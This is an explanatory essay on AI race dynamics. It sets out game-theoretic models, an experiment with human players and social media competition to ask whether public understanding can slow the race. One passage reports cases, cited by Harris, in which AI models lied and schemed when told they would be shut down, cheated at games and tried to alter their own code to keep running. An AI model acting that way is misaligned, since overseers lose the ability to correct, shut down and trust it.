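# Whether competition in AI development leads to outcomes people do not want, and what public understanding can change

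## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

An AI race is competition in which each company or state gains by being first or ahead, and so has a reason to move faster than it otherwise would. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are currently mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, with DeepSeek and several other Chinese firms close behind. Critics of the race, some of whom run companies in it, claim that competition is driving AI development towards results that the competitors and the public would reject, and that development would change course if enough people understood this.

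Someone can consistently accept the first half of the claim and reject the second. They can believe that the race will end badly and that no amount of public understanding will slow it, since people who know they are in a trap may still be unable to leave it.

### Harris's argument

Tristan Harris gave the clearest statement of both halves of the claim in a TED talk in Vancouver on 9 April 2025. Harris was a design ethicist at Google before he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigned first about social media and then about AI. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), the edited text of the talk, first distinguishes the "possible", what a technology could do for people, from the "probable", what its makers' incentives will turn it into. With social media, the possible was a voice for everyone, and the probable followed from a business model that rewarded companies for holding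 attention. Harris argues that the possible is larger with AI because an advance in general intelligence speeds up every science, whereas an advance in rocketry does nothing for biology. He says that companies and states are racing for the same reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work that people do.

Harris thinks the probable outcome depends on who holds the power. If developers spread AI without limits, he expects chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more fraud, easier hacking, and new help for anyone who wants to misuse biology. If governments restrict it to a few trusted players, he expects extreme surveillance and extreme concentrations of wealth and power. He wants a "narrow path" between the two, where responsibility grows with power at every level. All of this assumes that people can control the systems, which he also doubts. He cites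 cases in which models lied and schemed when told they would be shut down, cheated at games they were about to lose, and tried to change their own code to run longer.

Competition comes in at the next step, because a company that expects an enormous prize for reaching AGI first will regard lawsuits, lost jobs and safety risks as small by comparison and cut corners. Harris offers three signs of this: employees who gave up stock options worth millions to warn the public, what he takes to be an open admission by OpenAI that it will not hold back dangerous capabilities if other labs show no restraint, and a DeepSeek model that was unusually willing to help with biological weapons. These are signs of corner-cutting, but only the OpenAI example connects it to a rival's behaviour, and a monopolist in a hurry might cut the same corners. Chaos and concentrated power could also arise without a race,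 since a single developer would still have to choose between spreading its models and locking them up. The first half of the claim therefore rests mostly on the incentive to cut corners.

Harris argues that people follow this path, even if everybody dislikes it, because they believe it is inevitable. A builder who thinks that someone else will build the technology anyway goes ahead and builds it, so the belief becomes self-fulfilling. He says "difficult" would be more accurate than "inevitable" and leaves room to act. His remedy is clarity, which he says "generates agency". "If everyone knows that everyone knows that the path is insane", he argues, the rational choice is to coordinate on another one, even before anybody knows what it looks like. He cites the nuclear test ban, limits on heritable gene editing and the rescue of the ozone layer as precedents, but grants that AI is much harder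 than any of them.

### Three meanings of an unwanted outcome

Harris speaks of a future "no one wants". That phrase can cover three complaints, and different evidence bears on each.

An outcome is **worse by the competitors' own standards** if every developer would rather have all of them slow down than have all of them race. Harris relies on this meaning when he says that an AI builder in China or France, shown the same facts, would feel as uneasy as his audience in Vancouver. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replies that the labs are free to stop. According to Freedom Bunker's *We’re At The ‘Uncontrollability Point’* (2026), a write-up of a podcast interview, Harris answers that none of them can afford to, because a lab that halts just behind its rival loses its customers and revenue to that rival. This explains why a lab that wants a general halt might keep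 going, but it doesn't establish that any lab wants one, since a lab that prefers to race would also keep going.

Harris himself gives a reason for doubt. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he agreed with the host, Nate Hagens, that AI's benefits would go mostly to a tiny group. OpenAI is borrowing to pursue a return that he described as ownership of "the world economy". Someone who expects that return may well prefer the race.

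An outcome can also be **worse for third parties**. Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision an externality. Suppose a company gains 10 by releasing a model early, while outsiders lose 15 through fraud and damaged systems. The company would release it even with no rival and no false beliefs. A rival adds pressure, because a company that waits may lose the 10 to one that doesn't. Harris compares AI companies with banks in 2006, which had to use risky instruments or lose business to the banks that did. When the crash came, society bore the loss.

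This complaint is separate from the one about the competitors. Two shops in a price war would both like it to end, but their customers are better off while it lasts. A race that its participants regret may still be good for everyone else, and defenders of fast AI development can argue that the AI race is, because it produces cheaper and better models.

Finally, an outcome can be **contrary to what the public says it wants**. Polls and votes are evidence of this, though they may differ from people's interests or behaviour. Hagens said that ten or twelve people he had recently spoken to were hostile to AI but used it quite a bit. Harris saw no contradiction, because the tool helps the person who uses it while the harm is collective. Someone who stops using it loses that help but reduces the harm by almost nothing.

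### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of its games fit the argument about AI, and whether understanding can help depends on which one applies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and races only if it doesn't. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better.

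| What happens | Payoff to a developer in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to a developer in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival holds back gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing gives the developer one more point in either case, so its best choice doesn't depend on what it believes about its rival. Both developers therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

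In the assurance game, a developer's better choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is better when 4p > 1 + 2p, which means p is above 50%. A developer that puts the chance at 70% expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.4 from racing, so it holds back. At 30% it expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, so it races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone. The 50% threshold depends on these payoffs. If a developer lost 2 points by being left behind, instead of getting 0, it would need to be more than 75% sure that its rival would hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

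The assurance game is also called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the simplest version, the hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms also includes versions like the one above, in which a hunter who goes after a hare does a little better when the other goes after the stag.

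Harris called the AI race a prisoner's dilemma when he spoke to Hagens. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts this. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a model of whether to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In the model, W is the gain from winning, D is the loss from a catastrophe, and P is the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If a rival holds back, building is the better choice only when (1 − P) × W is larger than P × D, so restraint is better once P exceeds W / (W + D). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as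 bad.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a state that has held back has nothing to retaliate with once its rival's AI works. In the post's model, the threshold doesn't depend on the cost of losing, because the model assumes the rival is holding back. That seems right under that assumption, but the cost of losing still matters, because the worse it is to be left behind, the surer each side must be that the other will hold back before it does so itself. One reader of the post objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from dying of old age may value winning very highly, which pushes the threshold back up.

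Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar dividing line for two countries. The country that reaches AGI first gets A, the other gets B, and both suffer a shared harm c if either speeds up at the expense of safety. A country that holds back while its rival speeds up still has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. Speeding up alone therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma; if it is less, they are in an assurance game, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game. With made-up figures of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the dividing line is at c = 2.

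Externalities can change which game an actor faces. If the total harm is 10, a government that counts all of it is in an assurance game, while a company that expects to bear a tenth of it counts only 1 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies and their governments may therefore face different games over the same technology, which is easy to miss when people speak of "the" AI race.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when the same players face the dilemma many times, each can reward or punish what the other did before, and this prospect may lead both to show restraint. This reasoning applies poorly to AGI, which Abraham and colleagues treat as an event that happens once and ends the game. The threat of later punishment therefore weakens as players come to think that the event is near.

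### Common knowledge and the two routes

Harris's phrase about everyone knowing that everyone knows refers to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has learned that the teacher will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, they all know that the others know too, although nobody has learned anything new about the teacher. Real people may only ever approximate the endless series, but in the assurance game each developer just needs to be confident enough that its rival will hold back.

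So public understanding could matter in two ways. The first is by changing **beliefs**. If the heads of two labs each privately fear the race but think the other does not, both will race. A public exchange can show each that the other would also rather hold back, and in an assurance game that may raise p above the threshold without any change in the law. It may also fail to, because people can have common knowledge of the danger without common knowledge of restraint. Harris moves rather quickly from one to the other. Two developers can agree entirely about the risk and still race because neither can see what the other is training. Abraham and colleagues therefore want ways to verify restraint as well as a shared view of the risks.

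The other way public understanding can change the outcome is by changing **payoffs**, and this is the only way that works in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Even when the dilemma is common knowledge, both sides still race. Suppose alarmed voters obtain a law that takes 2 points from any developer that races. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, racing against a restrained rival then yields 2, less than the 3 from restraint, and racing against a racer yields −1, less than the 0 from restraint. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Liability for harm to outsiders can work in the same way, by making a company bear part of the externality it causes.

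A boycott is weaker. If customers leave a developer only when it is visibly less careful than its rival, they might take 1.5 points from one that races alone, leaving it with 2.5 instead of the 3 it would have got through restraint. When both race, customers have nowhere better to go, so neither developer loses points. The boycott therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the developers still need to trust each other. Harris seems to see this limit. He told Hagens that boycotts can "bend the incentives" but that an arms race would remain. Angelo (2026) reported in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* that he has also looked to a "massive political backlash". These remedies suit the prisoner's dilemma he describes, while the appeal to clarity in his TED talk suits an assurance game.

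The payoffs in both games are what the players believe them to be, so learning about the danger can turn one game into the other. *‘We need to slow down’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Harris told NBC that uncontrollable AI would be a risk whichever nation built it first. A government that came to believe this would put a lower value on winning. But learning more about AI can also raise that value. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments that understand AI well enough to fear it will also understand that economic and military predominance depends on it. In the RAND model's terms, A rises along with c, and c does not necessarily rise faster.

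The behavior of developers and states can help show which game they are in. If it is an assurance game, open talk and a way to check on each other should bring restraint without penalties. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, promises should fail when a rival moves ahead, and last only where breaking them carries a penalty. Grace asks in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run four of the leading developers and all warn of the danger, could not just agree on a mutual pause. Her question is hard to answer if they are in an assurance game. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, all four could sincerely share her fears and still need an outside party to change the incentives to race.

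## Models of an AI race and an experiment with human players

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game give a developer only two choices, to race or to hold back. In practice a developer decides how much testing to do and has some idea of how close its rivals are. Several researchers have built models with these features, and two of the researchers have had people play a race for money. Across these models, a better understanding of the danger can slow the race, leave it unchanged or speed it up, depending on who suffers the disaster and what each side expects of the other.

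### How much safety a leader can afford

Later work on AI races often starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

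A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, the loss a team feels when a rival wins safely. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it stays back, the leader wins, and the follower gets 1 − e with probability s. It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

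s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is s = Δ/e, or full safety if that ratio is above 1.

With a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower would get 0.2 by undercutting and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing, so it does not undercut. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower would get 0.4 by undercutting and only 0.3 by losing, so it would undercut and take the lead. If enmity is halved to 0.25, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

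In the first example, the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.5 if the leader could take full precautions without fear of being overtaken. Because they race, they get 0.4 and 0.2. Both teams are worse off by their own standards, although neither has misjudged the danger.

The risk is higher if the teams underestimate the danger. Suppose we add to the model that both teams believe the chance of disaster is half what it really is. The follower is then keener to undercut the leader, who has to lower its safety level to 0.2, where a follower with no precautions could at best draw level. The true risk is now 80%, and it falls to 60% if someone convinces both teams of the real danger. But understanding the shared danger can't remove the part of the risk that comes from the small gap and the enmity between the teams.

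### Enmity, more teams and knowledge of rivals

People can do more about enmity than about the other factors, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams reduce it by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) worked out what would happen if the teams agreed in advance to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. This narrows the difference between winning and losing, which affects the race in the same way as lower enmity.

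Suppose that the winner in the first example gives half of the prize to causes that both teams like nearly as much as winning, so that seeing the money go there is only 20% as bad as a disaster. In the formula of Bova and colleagues, the effective enmity then drops from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Both teams would gain by signing. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65, even though it gives away half of its winnings, and the follower's rises from 0.2 to 0.47. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to break its promise. In their proposal, the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody has to commit first.

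In the model, more enmity always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, because the leader is then more likely to have a close rival. The danger also depends on what the teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Each capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. A team can gain at most 1 by dropping all its precautions, so when µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for some sample values.

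| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team in that position has to weigh the small chance that cutting safety slightly would win it the race against the harm the cut would do if the team was going to win anyway. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how close its nearest rival is, and when capabilities are random the gap is often small.

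Knowing everyone's capability can still be better than knowing only one's own, as in the last row. A weak team that doesn't know its rivals' capability has to allow for stronger ones and cuts its safety, even if they are just as weak. Extra teams can also help when each knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut safety and the winner of a larger field is rarely weak.

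The risk rises when teams know who is ahead and by how much. In every column of the table, the teams know exactly how likely each level of safety is to end in disaster, so the result doesn't show that people are better off not knowing how dangerous AI is. It also doesn't count against Harris's hope that everyone will know that everyone knows the path is dangerous, because he means knowledge of the shared risk.

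This complicates verification, though. Inspectors who confirm that a rival has paused its training run will probably also learn how far the run had got. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams in a hostile race might keep their capabilities secret, but they note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. In 2013 they thought developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now release models that their rivals can test the same day, so the last column probably fits current conditions better.

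### When skipping precautions pays

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its level of safety once. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), two teams choose again in every round. A team that plays SAFE pays for its precautions and advances one step. A team that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and advances further, 1.5 steps in the paper's main example. In each round the teams split the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they share if they finish together. With a market worth 4 per round and precautions that cost 1, two SAFE teams get 1 each per round and two UNSAFE teams get 2 each. If one team plays SAFE and the other UNSAFE, the SAFE team gets 0.6 and the UNSAFE team gets 2.4.

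A team that always plays UNSAFE runs a risk r of losing everything, and a team that plays UNSAFE half the time runs half that risk. In each round, there is also a chance that others find out a team played UNSAFE, in which case it earns nothing from the market that round. Han and colleagues simulated 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then repeat their rival's last move.

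When the end of the race is near, the final prize is much larger than the market income, so the conditions are simpler. Let v be the speed of an UNSAFE team, B the prize and W the number of rounds that a SAFE team needs. Two SAFE teams each earn B/(2W) per round. Two UNSAFE teams finish v times as fast, so each earns v(1 − r)B/(2W) per round once the risk r is included. Mutual safety is therefore better for both teams if v(1 − r) is less than 1. This happens when r is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33% for v = 1.5.

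An individual team is more tempted to play UNSAFE. Suppose it thinks its rival is equally likely to play SAFE or UNSAFE. If it plays SAFE, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it plays UNSAFE, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and gets it sooner, unless disaster strikes. SAFE is the better choice only if r is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78% when v = 1.5. Above that point, safe play also tends to spread by imitation. Han and colleagues therefore distinguish three zones, with a dilemma between 33% and 78%. Their payoffs for teams that never change course divide the dilemma zone at 67%, above which a team no longer gains by playing UNSAFE against a rival that is certain to play SAFE.

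| Risk r from never taking precautions | Better for both teams | What spreads by imitation | The game between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | No conflict |
| 33% to 67% | SAFE | UNSAFE | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | SAFE | UNSAFE | Assurance game that needs a lot of trust |
| Above 78% | SAFE | SAFE | Assurance game that needs less trust |

At a risk of 70%, a team has to be 82% sure that its rival will play SAFE before it will too. At 90%, it only has to be 18% sure. So if developers came to believe that the risk was 90% when they had thought it was 50%, their situation would change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game in which they need only a little trust to play SAFE. This is the strongest support any of these models gives Harris's belief in clarity. The support weakens as competitors join, because it takes only one UNSAFE team to win. With five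 teams, the dilemma covers risks from 33% to 94%.

The first row of the table, where recklessness looks useful, depends on whose payoffs the model counts and how it values speed. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff of the players, who are all developers. They also examined disasters that hurt the rival team, which leave these boundaries unchanged, but the model doesn't include the public. Two UNSAFE teams win the same prize as two SAFE ones in two-thirds of the time, which the model counts as earning 50% more per round. Anyone who cares more about whether AGI goes well than about getting it a few years earlier would put the dividing line below 33%.

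When the end of the race is far away and market income matters more than the final prize, careful play spreads much more easily, sometimes even when both players would earn more by being reckless. With the payoffs above and no chance of being found out, players who start SAFE and copy their rival can displace the reckless ones once the risk exceeds 25%, although two UNSAFE teams would earn more than two SAFE ones until it reaches 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should find out which kind of race is going on before it intervenes.

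### The suicide region

A disaster in the SAFE/UNSAFE game costs the players only what they have gained. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers one that also does enormous damage to both sides, whoever caused it. Two rivals each decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability q the AGI is safe and the leader gets its value V, while the follower gets nothing. With probability 1 − q there is a catastrophe, which costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are

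leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: −(1 − q)D

The catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a rival's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/q, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V is above (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because rivals in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

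Suppose deployment costs 10, each side loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The suicide region then covers AGI values from 12.5 to 37.5. If the AGI is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. Each side would rather be the leader, but both would be better off if nobody deployed, since they would lose nothing and more safety research would raise the 80%. If each side would instead lose 200 in a catastrophe, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5, so the greater danger makes the rush more wasteful without discouraging it.

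This is a discouraging result for anyone who hopes that understanding will help, but it depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy. Tan compares leading with following, and a follower is someone whose rival has deployed. Suppose instead that the rival will wait with probability p if the other side waits. Deploying first still yields −10. Waiting yields 0 if the rival waits and −20 if it doesn't, so waiting is better on average when p is above 50%. If the catastrophe is a loss of 200, deploying first yields −30 and waiting against a rival that deploys yields −40, so waiting is better on average when p is above just 25%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters if the rival might wait.

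Tan acknowledges this difference when he compares his model with the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which a large enough shared harm turns the race into an assurance game. He says their model describes countries that still have to decide whether to race, while his describes a race in which the rival's acceleration is already a given. Whether the suicide region applies to AI therefore depends on whether developers are right to take each other's acceleration for granted, which can't be determined from the model.

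In a second version of the model, knowing about the danger makes the race faster, because each side believes its own AGI would be safer than the rival's. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of success at 80% and the rival's at 70%, and a catastrophe has a cost of 100. By its own estimate, deploying first then brings an extra benefit of 10. That cancels the cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy an AGI of almost no value just to keep the rival from deploying. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the larger this benefit becomes. Tan finds such reasoning in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has justified his company's part in the race by what others would do in its place. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

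Tan proposes two ways of doing that. The first is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In his equations, this is an extra loss for the leader alone if the AGI is unsafe. In the example, a penalty of 100 would stop anyone from deploying at an expected loss, and one of 200 would make the leader count the harm to both sides. He concedes that nobody could post a deposit equal to twice the cost of global ruin, so the idea suits survivable accidents better. The second is to share the prize. If the follower got 40% of it, the leader in the example would wait until the AGI was worth 62.5, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two of them combined. At 50%, there would be no reason to rush.

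He considers monitoring alone less reliable. It would calm the rivals as long as both could see that AGI was far off, but a laggard who saw the other side about to succeed might rush to deploy an unsafe system. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar danger in rivals knowing each other's capabilities.

### What happened when people played

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the SAFE/UNSAFE game. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some failed a comprehension test or ran out of time, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. The average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African.

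Each participant played a company in a race for technological supremacy against one anonymous competitor. In every round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them forward one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. The round payoffs were the same as in the example from Han and colleagues. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had advanced furthest by the end got 100 points, or each got 50 if they were level. Participants earned £2 for every 100 points, plus a fixed fee of £2.

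Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for a player who always chose UNSAFE, and proportionally lower for one who chose it only some of the time. The first four rows below give a player's expected points for two unvarying strategies. The last row gives the share of participants' choices that were UNSAFE from the second round on.

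| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always SAFE | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always UNSAFE | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always UNSAFE against always SAFE | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always SAFE against always UNSAFE | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Observed UNSAFE choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, and people played UNSAFE more often in it than in the other two.

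People chose UNSAFE more than half the time, even though two players who always played UNSAFE could expect 7 points each and two who always played SAFE could expect 59. By these totals, the 60% and 90% versions are assurance games, and in the 90% version a player would need very little trust in the other for SAFE to be the better choice. But some of the unsafe play may have been sensible, because players could mix their moves and gain from an occasional UNSAFE. Someone who plays UNSAFE once in nine rounds beats an always-SAFE rival by half a step. Even in the 90% version, this carries only a 10% risk and gives an expected total of about 99 points.

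After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their opponent's last move. If the opponent had just played UNSAFE, the odds that a participant would do so next were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. Part of this may reflect lasting differences in how reckless the pairs were. In the analysis planned in advance, which gives every pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

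The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played SAFE, a participant who was one step further behind had about 1.3 times the odds of playing UNSAFE. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for people's first moves, and not significant otherwise. After a round in which the participant had played UNSAFE, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to play it again. An effect of falling behind is plausible, but confirming it would take a new experiment designed to test for it.

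Fernández Domingos and Han point out that these patterns came from exploratory analysis and do not prove cause and effect. They also note that the race was short and simple, and that the risk fell on the player alone, whereas a real accident could harm many others. They varied only the risk and kept the competition the same throughout. Every player had a rival, so we can't tell from the results how much of the unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the higher payoff that UNSAFE offered in every round.

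The experiment shows that knowing the risk wasn't enough to make players cautious. Everyone had passed a test on the rules, and the screen displayed each player's accumulated risk in every round, so the danger was common knowledge. However, the players couldn't talk or make promises, so they had no assurance that others would hold back, and they were risking only a few pounds.

### Where real developers may differ

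All of these models give an outsized reward to whoever finishes first. AI companies also earn money along the way by selling competing AI systems, and in the game of Han and colleagues, this steady income lets careful play spread when the finish is far off. A developer that expects a gradual market has less reason to skip precautions than one that expects a single decisive breakthrough. Because expectations drive the behaviour, a company that believes the winner will take everything will race even if the prize turns out not to exist.

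The models also assume that safety slows a team down. In Armstrong's model, a team gives up one unit of its score for every unit of safety. If customers paid more for a safer AI system, the team would recover some of that loss, and the leader could take more precautions. Han and colleagues include a market penalty for recklessness, in which an UNSAFE team that others find out about loses its income for that round. This penalty hardly matters near the end of a race, because one round's income is small compared with the final prize.

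How careful a developer is depends heavily on who suffers in a disaster. Bova and colleagues note that a disaster in Armstrong's model harms every firm equally, which would fit a catastrophe that destroyed everything or one that led to a complete ban on the technology. The harm from smaller accidents is less evenly spread. If most of it falls on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers, a greater danger makes the developer more careful, as in the SAFE/UNSAFE game. If most of it falls on outsiders, the developer is more reckless than in any of the examples so far. If a disaster harmed Armstrong's two teams only half as much as he assumes, the leader's safety in the first example would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 80%.

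Real developers are also fewer and less alike than simulated players. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the SAFE/UNSAFE game on networks in which players compete only with their neighbours. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, little changed. When a few players had many connections and most had few, unsafe play became rarer under almost all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry by targeting a few of its members. This is encouraging for AI, where a handful of companies lead development, provided that other companies would copy their caution as readily as they copy their products.

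The assumption that players copy one another is also doubtful. The simulated players learn by imitating those who have done well over many races, some of which ended badly. If AGI happens only once, nobody will be able to learn from earlier races that went wrong. But unlike the simulated players and the people on Prolific, companies can negotiate, sign contracts, let inspectors in or merge, and their staff can object. Fernández Domingos and Han would like to see experiments that add monitoring, binding commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown, to find out whether players stop answering one unsafe move with another once they can hold each other to account.

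## Competition for attention in social media and chatbots

Harris treats social media as the precedent for AI, because its companies have competed for years under incentives their users never chose. Most platforms charge nothing and sell advertising, so their revenue depends on how many people use them and for how long. Staff test small changes, such as videos that play automatically, on some users and keep the changes that hold people longest. Rivals then copy what works. After TikTok's feed of short videos became popular, Instagram added Reels and YouTube added Shorts.

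A platform that does less to capture attention loses users' time to other platforms, because people have only so many hours. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, paid people to close their accounts for several weeks and tracked what some of them did on their phones instead. Most of the time they had spent on Facebook, and all of the time they had spent on Instagram, went to other apps. Closing an account is a bigger change than losing one feature, but the result suggests that the apps compete for the same time.

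Suppose two platforms each get 60 minutes of a user's day, and a new feature takes 15 minutes from the rival and 10 from the user's sleep. If only one platform adds it, that platform gets 85 minutes and the other 45. If both add it, the 15 minutes cancel out and each gets 70. Both companies are better off than before, but the user has lost 20 minutes of sleep. A single company that owned both platforms would have added the feature too.

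The result changes if the feature is expensive. Suppose it costs each company as much as 12 minutes of use brings in, perhaps in lawsuits or payments to video makers. After that cost, a company that adds the feature alone earns the equivalent of 73 minutes, but if both add it, each earns 58, less than the original 60. Neither gains by dropping it alone, because it would then earn only 45. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a monopolist would have left the feature out. So competition can make things worse for users, but some of the harm would occur without it.

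### Why using a product does not show that people are glad it exists

Users can also be in a trap. Economists usually measure what a free app is worth to someone by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) compared that amount with the value of having everyone give up the app together. The study surveyed more than 1,000 students at American colleges about TikTok or Instagram in the summer of 2023.

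Each student first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student would receive it only if their answers implied that they would accept. Since their answers didn't affect the size of the offer, students gained nothing by exaggerating. They then answered the same question assuming that the other participants at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to deactivate at once. The researchers told them that this would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

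| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user wants for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user wants for leaving when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

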